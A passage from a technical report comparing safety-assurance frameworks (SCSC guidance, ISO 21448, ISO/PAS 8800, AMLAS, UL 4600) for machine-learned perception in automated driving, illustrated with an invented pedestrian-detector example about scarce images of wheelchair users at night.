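| PLT1-2, define acceptably safe behaviour | Identify hazards, evaluate risk, set acceptance criteria | The SCSC suggests ways to find unsafe outcomes but not how to set a limit on remaining risk |
| PLT1-5, verify the platform's behaviour | Plan verification and validation, evaluate known and unknown scenarios | ISO also requires an evaluation of the risk from unknown scenarios |
| PLT1-6, monitor for new hazards | Monitor in operation, resolve problems | The SCSC includes cybersecurity |
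| COM1-4, protect against distribution shift | Identify insufficiencies and triggering conditions, monitor in operation | A triggering condition can be present without any distribution shift |

The most important difference is in verification. Under PLT1-5, the SCSC recommends starting with simulation and controlled tests, and measuring how well the evidence covers the range of situations the platform will meet. It also warns that a simulation may not represent the real world well enough. Under PLT1-2, it acknowledges that developers will find it hard to be confident they have identified every relevant situation. But the guidance has no step for estimating the risk from situations they have missed, so a team could achieve excellent coverage of the situations on its list and still know little about the rest.

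Distribution shift and triggering conditions are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. If the training set contained many images with low sun, the glare would not be a shift, but the camera might still be unable to make out the pedestrian. The SCSC also notes that researchers have found statistical differences between training and test data that had no discernible effect on performance. A shift detector therefore cannot replace the search for triggering conditions, but it could help with that search once the car is on the road, because unfamiliar inputs are a sensible place to look for unknown hazardous scenarios.

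The two documents are closest on monitoring, which the SCSC describes on two timescales. A car that leaves its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate, must do something safe immediately. If cars leave it routinely, the developers need to change something more basic, such as the requirements or the operators' training. A large fleet may produce too much data to analyse in full, so the SCSC also expects developers to justify which data they examine.

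The SCSC guidance has no equivalent of ISO 21448's four scenario areas or its chain from triggering condition to hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, whereas developers can use the SCSC guidance for other systems, such as medical diagnosis. A diagnosis system can also fail without a fault, perhaps because a scan is too poor to show a tumour. Its developers could borrow ISO 21448's reasoning, but they would have to replace the driving scenarios and accident rates with clinical ones. The SCSC guidance also has objectives on attacks and on software and hardware faults, which ISO 21448 leaves to other standards.

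ISO/PAS 8800 would be a closer match for the SCSC's computation level. Both cover data, requirements for the model and the choice of AI technology. The main difference is that ISO/PAS 8800 ties this work to vehicle-level risk and to the other ISO standards, while the SCSC leaves developers to make those connections in their own field.

### Using SOTIF with UL 4600 and AMLAS

Developers can follow the ISO 21448 process to find hazardous scenarios and estimate the remaining risk, then use the results as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case. Although ISO 21448 applies to cars that can drive themselves without constant supervision (level 3 and above), *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for them. The paper recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083, which covers the design, verification and validation of automated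 driving systems.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is an early Swedish example of combining SOTIF with AMLAS. The team built SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians, and ran it in an industry-grade simulator. SMIRK uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and a second mechanism to recognise inputs unlike its training data. The team used SOTIF to define the kind of hazard it had to address, then followed AMLAS to develop the machine-learned component and argue that it was safe. The team believed this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS independent of the method's developers.

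The team concluded that it had enough evidence for the component, but even a deliberately minimal operational design domain produced a large safety case, with 34 items of evidence. It also found practical problems:

- Synthetic training images were a particular weakness for negative examples, the ones that should not count as pedestrians.
- Measures of object detection were hard to interpret, so staff needed training in them.
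- The formula for choosing the best model contained important trade-offs, which the whole team had to agree on.

Borg and colleagues published the complete safety case, so others can inspect how they turned two high-level frameworks into specific decisions. But they used a draft of ISO 21448, and their results come from a simulator. The study is stronger evidence that the frameworks are compatible than that a real car built this way would be safe.

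*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies of perception systems to argue that developers should apply AI standards alongside functional safety and SOTIF. It focuses on components that ISO 26262 classes as "QM", for which ordinary quality management is supposed to be enough, and shows how weaknesses in their AI can still have critical safety implications. The SCSC guidance offers some protection against such weaknesses because its objectives apply even to low-criticality systems.

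## What would each framework ask of the same training data?

AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 would give developers the best chance of finding a gap in their training data, because both make developers write requirements for the dataset and check the images against them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's data guidance offers less on machine learning but applies to many more kinds of data. All the frameworks leave developers to work out how many images are enough.

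### An invented example

Suppose a team is building a pedestrian detector for a car that will drive in a city day and night. The team has 100,000 images, each showing one pedestrian, and 200 of them show wheelchair users at night. It holds a random tenth of the images out of training for verification. That tenth should contain about 20 of the 200, but it could contain 12 or 28 by chance.

The detector then finds all 20. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of no misses in 20 is (1 − p)^20. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

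(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So the detector could still be missing about 14% of wheelchair users at night. The overall score would not show this, because even a detector that missed all 20 of these users and found everybody else would score 99.8%.

To show a miss rate below 1%, the team would need 299 independent cases without a miss, or 473 with one miss. It has only 200 images. Even if it used them all for verification and found no misses, it could only show a miss rate below about 1.5%, and it would have no images left for training.

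The cases may not be independent either. If the 20 images are video frames of four people, the team has closer to four independent cases, and the limit rises to about 53%. A random split also tends to put frames of the same person in both the training and verification sets, so the team would be testing the detector on people it was trained on.

The table shows where each framework would most likely expose the problem. The matches are this report's judgement, and the publishers have not stated them.

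| Framework | Step | What would bring the gap to light |
|---|---|---|
| Data guidance | Risk identification | Working out what could happen if the images are incomplete or too few |
| AMLAS | Stage 3, data validation | Comparing the images with written data requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety analysis of the dataset | Looking for weaknesses that could violate a safety requirement |
| Autonomy guidance | COM1-3 | Showing that the data captures the required behaviour |
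| UL 4600 | Safety case for the autonomy functions | Defending the claim that the training data is adequate |

### Applying the data properties

Under the data guidance, the team first has to name its data artefacts, and it could make a mistake here. In version 3.7, the last edition before the 2026 rewrite, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) advises users to describe artefacts at the highest level that fits the system description, to avoid an excessively long list. The team would then list "training images" as a single artefact of 100,000 items and see nothing obviously wrong with it. The Club allows users to refine artefacts later, and this team would need to do so.

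Four of the data properties are especially relevant:

- **Completeness** means that nothing is missing or lost. All 100,000 files may be intact, but the set is still incomplete for a car that has to detect wheelchair users at night.
- **Fidelity** is how well the data maps to the real world. If staff made the 200 images by filming a colleague in a borrowed wheelchair in a floodlit car park, they would be a poor guide to an unlit street.
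- **Traceability** means that people can link the data back to its source. Without it, the team cannot tell whether the 20 verification images show twenty people or four.
- **Goldilocks** means neither too much data nor too little. The team has too few images of wheelchair users at night, and it may have too many near-identical daytime images for anybody to review properly.

To find the risks, the team can hold a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which people from several disciplines apply guidewords to each property and discuss the consequences. The guidewords for completeness include "partial loss" and "insufficient", and those for Goldilocks include "too little". These prompts are useful, but the team still has to think of specific omissions, such as wheelchair users.

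Version 4.0 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club guidance adds a more direct requirement that organisations consider how missing, hidden and obscured data could affect safety, and plan for it. This fits the example well because the problem lies in images the team never collected, and checking the existing files would not reveal it.

### Assigning an assurance level

Volume 2 of version 4.0 has a chapter on assigning data safety assurance levels (DSALs). The 2026 rewrite left the process largely unchanged, so the method in version 3.7 should still be a reasonable guide, although the details may differ. In that method, users rate the severity of the possible harm and the likelihood that a data error will lead to it, then read the level from a matrix, with DSAL4 requiring the most rigour.

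| Severity | High likelihood | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slight injury to one or two people | DSAL1 | DSAL0 | DSAL0 |
| Moderate: slight injuries to several people, or one serious injury | DSAL2 | DSAL1 | DSAL0 |
| Significant: slight injuries to many people, or a few serious injuries | DSAL3 | DSAL2 | DSAL1 |
| Major: serious injuries to a number of people, or one death | DSAL4 | DSAL3 | DSAL2 |
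| Catastrophic: several deaths | DSAL4 | DSAL4 | DSAL3 |

A car that fails to detect a wheelchair user could kill that person, so the severity is "Major". For likelihood, the team rates five characteristics: how directly a data failure would lead to an accident, how much the system depends on the data, and how hard it would be to prevent, detect and correct an error. If the car relies only on this detector and nothing else would catch the problem, every rating is high and the images get DSAL4. If a radar provides an independent check, the dependency rating falls to medium and the images get DSAL3.

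The level falls because the lowest of the five ratings determines the likelihood. The Safety-Critical Systems Club concedes that this may seem counterintuitive, and tells users to apply only the characteristics that are valid for the issue in question. For example, if a second person checks every label, the team should not rate detection as medium on that basis, because checking labels does not reveal missing images. That rating would also reduce the level to DSAL3.

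The guidance has tables of methods for each DSAL, but a DSAL is not a statistical measure. At DSAL4, the team would know to treat the gap seriously, but it would still need a calculation like the one above to find that it needs about 300 cases.

### What the data guidance has on AI

Version 4.0 covers AI and machine learning in Chapters 8 and 9 of Volume 2. Much of the old appendix material moved into the main text in this version, so these chapters probably build on two appendices in version 3.7, one on machine learning and the other on AI and autonomy. The Safety Critical Systems Club plans further work on machine learning, large language models and generative AI.

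The machine-learning appendix describes the general form of the wheelchair problem. Rare hazardous cases may never turn up while a team is collecting data, and staging them can be too dangerous or expensive. A model trained on few such cases is poorly prepared for them, and a test set with few of them shows little about how the model will handle them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests using simulation and artificial data, but warns that simulated data may be unrealistic and that adding many rare events could make the model worse in ordinary conditions.

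The appendix also recommends avoiding overlap between the training and validation sets, including data from the same sources and environments. The team should therefore split its images by person and location instead of assigning individual images at random.

The appendix refers readers to AMLAS, the autonomy guidance and ISO 21448, which it cites for its process of extending a system when it meets previously unknown situations. It does not mention ISO/PAS 8800, which was then very new. It also states that few standards existed for such data and that quantifying how much is enough was difficult.

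The other appendix mostly covers the wider effects of AI, such as job losses, inequality and existential risk, and the team could use little of it. The exception is a passage on bias, which recommends that committees vet training sets because one member may spot something the others missed. In one of its examples, car-park cameras could not read some number plates because of slight imperfections in the coating that people easily ignore. A committee that included a wheelchair user might well find the gap in the pedestrian images faster than a HAZOP would.

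### AMLAS Stage 3

In Stage 3 of AMLAS, developers write requirements for the data, create the datasets and validate them against those requirements. The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and they have to follow from the safety requirements that the developers wrote for the model in Stage 2.

For the pedestrian detector, relevance would mean that the images resemble those this car's camera will capture on the roads where it will drive. Accuracy mainly concerns the labels, such as whether a box around a wheelchair user includes the chair. Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind of pedestrian, and completeness concerns whether the images cover the range of people and conditions the detector has to handle.

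If the team had written a completeness requirement for wheelchair users in every lighting condition, validation would show that the 200 images fall short. The team would then have to collect more or justify the shortfall. It would also have to record how it collected and processed the images, which should help it find out how many different people they show.

But this works only if Stage 2 went well. Given a robustness requirement to detect people "in any pose", the developers might never think to count wheelchairs. They could then write data requirements about standing, walking and crouching pedestrians, meet them all, and finish Stage 3 with no requirement that covers wheelchair users.

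The random tenth would also be a problem because AMLAS requires verification data that the developers have not seen, and here they collected and labelled all 100,000 images before setting some aside. Someone else should build the verification set and deliberately look for difficult cases, rather than accept however many a random sample happens to contain.

### The ISO/PAS 8800 dataset lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets, from gathering images to maintaining them after the car is on the road. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the fullest public illustration, taking a traffic-sign detector through the process. Hawkins also led the work on AMLAS, and the use case applies AMLAS's four data criteria. It therefore shows how closely the two frameworks can fit together, but other developers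 might apply ISO/PAS 8800 differently.

The most useful addition is a safety analysis of the dataset. Developers must look for "dataset insufficiencies", find their root causes and work out whether the insufficiencies could violate a safety requirement. They must then specify countermeasures and trace each dataset requirement to the safety requirements for the AI system.

For the pedestrian detector, the analysis might go like this:

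1. The safety requirement is that the detector misses no more than 1% of wheelchair users at night.
2. The insufficiency is that the verification set has about 20 relevant images, which cannot show a miss rate below 14%.
3. The root cause is that the team drove mostly by day and in places with few wheelchair users.
4. The countermeasure is to collect images of at least 299 more people for verification, and others for training.

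The first step matters most because, without a specific target for wheelchair users, the team would have no reason to treat 20 images as insufficient.

Hawkins's example also shows how a data requirement can look reasonable but fall short. One requirement calls for samples of every viable combination of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Hawkins's levels for these features produce 1,728 combinations, though some will not be viable. The original collection had about 52,000 images and 43 types of sign. Spread evenly, the images would come to about 30 per combination, and less than one per type of sign within each. The requirement does not say how many samples a combination needs, so the pedestrian team could satisfy a similar one with a single image of a wheelchair user at night.

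Another requirement is an equal number of images of each sign. In the example, the developers have too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so they merge them into one class. That may be fine if the car should respond to a deer sign and a cattle sign in the same way. But merging wheelchair users into a general "pedestrian" class would make the pedestrian dataset look balanced while hiding a shortage of wheelchair users.

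The verification set in the use case is much better suited to finding the problem. People outside the development team create it, and they add images at the extremes of each condition. After talking to domain experts, they also add combinations of conditions that are difficult for human drivers or have been difficult for earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where they cannot get real images, they alter existing ones.

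Hawkins then tests how much haze the chosen model can tolerate before it performs below the required level. The pedestrian team could do the same with darkness, which would tell it more than 20 simple passes would. The team would still be testing the same few people, though, so darkening the images would not replace the missing ones.

The word "validation" means different things in these frameworks. In version 3.7 of the data guidance, validation data is for checking the trained model independently. In ISO/PAS 8800, developers use it to evaluate models during development. AMLAS and the autonomy guidance call the independent set "verification data". A team that mixed up these terms could give its developers the images it meant to keep from them.

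### Objectives COM1-1 to COM1-4

The autonomy guidance has four objectives on data, and the gap would affect each of them differently.

COM1-1 covers acquiring and controlling data. The team would need to know where its images came from and who had changed them, which would help it work out how many people they show. COM1-2 covers pre-processing. If the team shrinks its images to speed up training, the thin wheels of a distant chair could disappear into a dark background. The team would then have fewer than 200 useful images without having deleted any.

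COM1-3 is the objective most likely to expose the gap, because the team has to show that the data captures the behaviour it wants from the algorithm. The team would struggle to show this for every wheelchair user the car might meet at night with only 200 images out of 100,000. But the team must choose how to show it, and a team that reported only the total number of pedestrians might wrongly conclude that it had done enough.

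COM1-4, on distribution shift, would be of limited help. If wheelchair users at night make up 0.2% of pedestrians both in the training data and in service, there is no shift to detect, and the pedestrian detector could still miss one in seven of them. A shift detector might raise an alarm if the car started working near a hospital, where the proportion was higher.

Stage 3 of AMLAS covers much the same topics as the SCSC data objectives but gives the team more guidance, with named criteria and a required validation step. The advantage of the SCSC guidance is that it also has objectives for the architecture and the platform, so the team would have to consider what the car should do when the detector is wrong.

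### UL 4600

UL 4600 covers training data under autonomy functions and treats stored and transmitted data separately. This makes sense because the two kinds of problem need different remedies. A checksum can detect a network fault that corrupts 5,000 images on their way to the training computers, but it would not detect the problem with the 200 wheelchair images.

The developers would have to defend the training data in the safety case, and an assessor could challenge a claim that rested on 20 images. UL 4600's long lists of prompts help here, because developers who work through detailed prompts about road users are more likely to think of wheelchairs than developers who start with a general objective about required behaviour. UL 4600 also gives developers a way to catch the problem after launch, if they choose a safety performance indicator that counts late detections of wheelchair users,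 but by then those people are already sharing the road with the car.

### Breadth, depth and cross-references

The data guidance is by far the broadest of these frameworks in the data it covers. Version 3.7 lists 25 categories of safety-related data, and training data is only one of them. For the same car, the team might also need to consider:

- maps that show where the pedestrian crossings are
- configuration data that sets how confident the detector must be before the car brakes
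- maintenance records that show whether a garage realigned the camera after replacing the windscreen
- training records for the people who label the images

An error in any of these could cause the car to hit a pedestrian, however good the training set was. For example, if the garage left the camera pointing slightly too high, the detector might miss people low to the ground, including wheelchair users. AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 cover how to specify, split and check data for learning in much more detail, but developers would need other guidance on a garage's records.

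The two SCSC documents refer to each other, though not always where a developer would most need it. The autonomy guidance refers readers to the data guidance for off-platform information such as maps, but the pedestrian team would have just as much reason to use the data guidance on its own images. Version 3.3 of the data guidance (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) introduces the autonomy group's work at the front, and version 3.7 recommends that work in its machine-learning appendix.

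It is unclear whether AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800 cites the SCSC's data guidance. Hawkins's use case uses the four AMLAS criteria, not the SCSC's longer list of properties. That list could still be a useful supplement because it includes traceability and Goldilocks, which are not among the four criteria. Traceability would let the team check whether its 20 images show 20 people or four.
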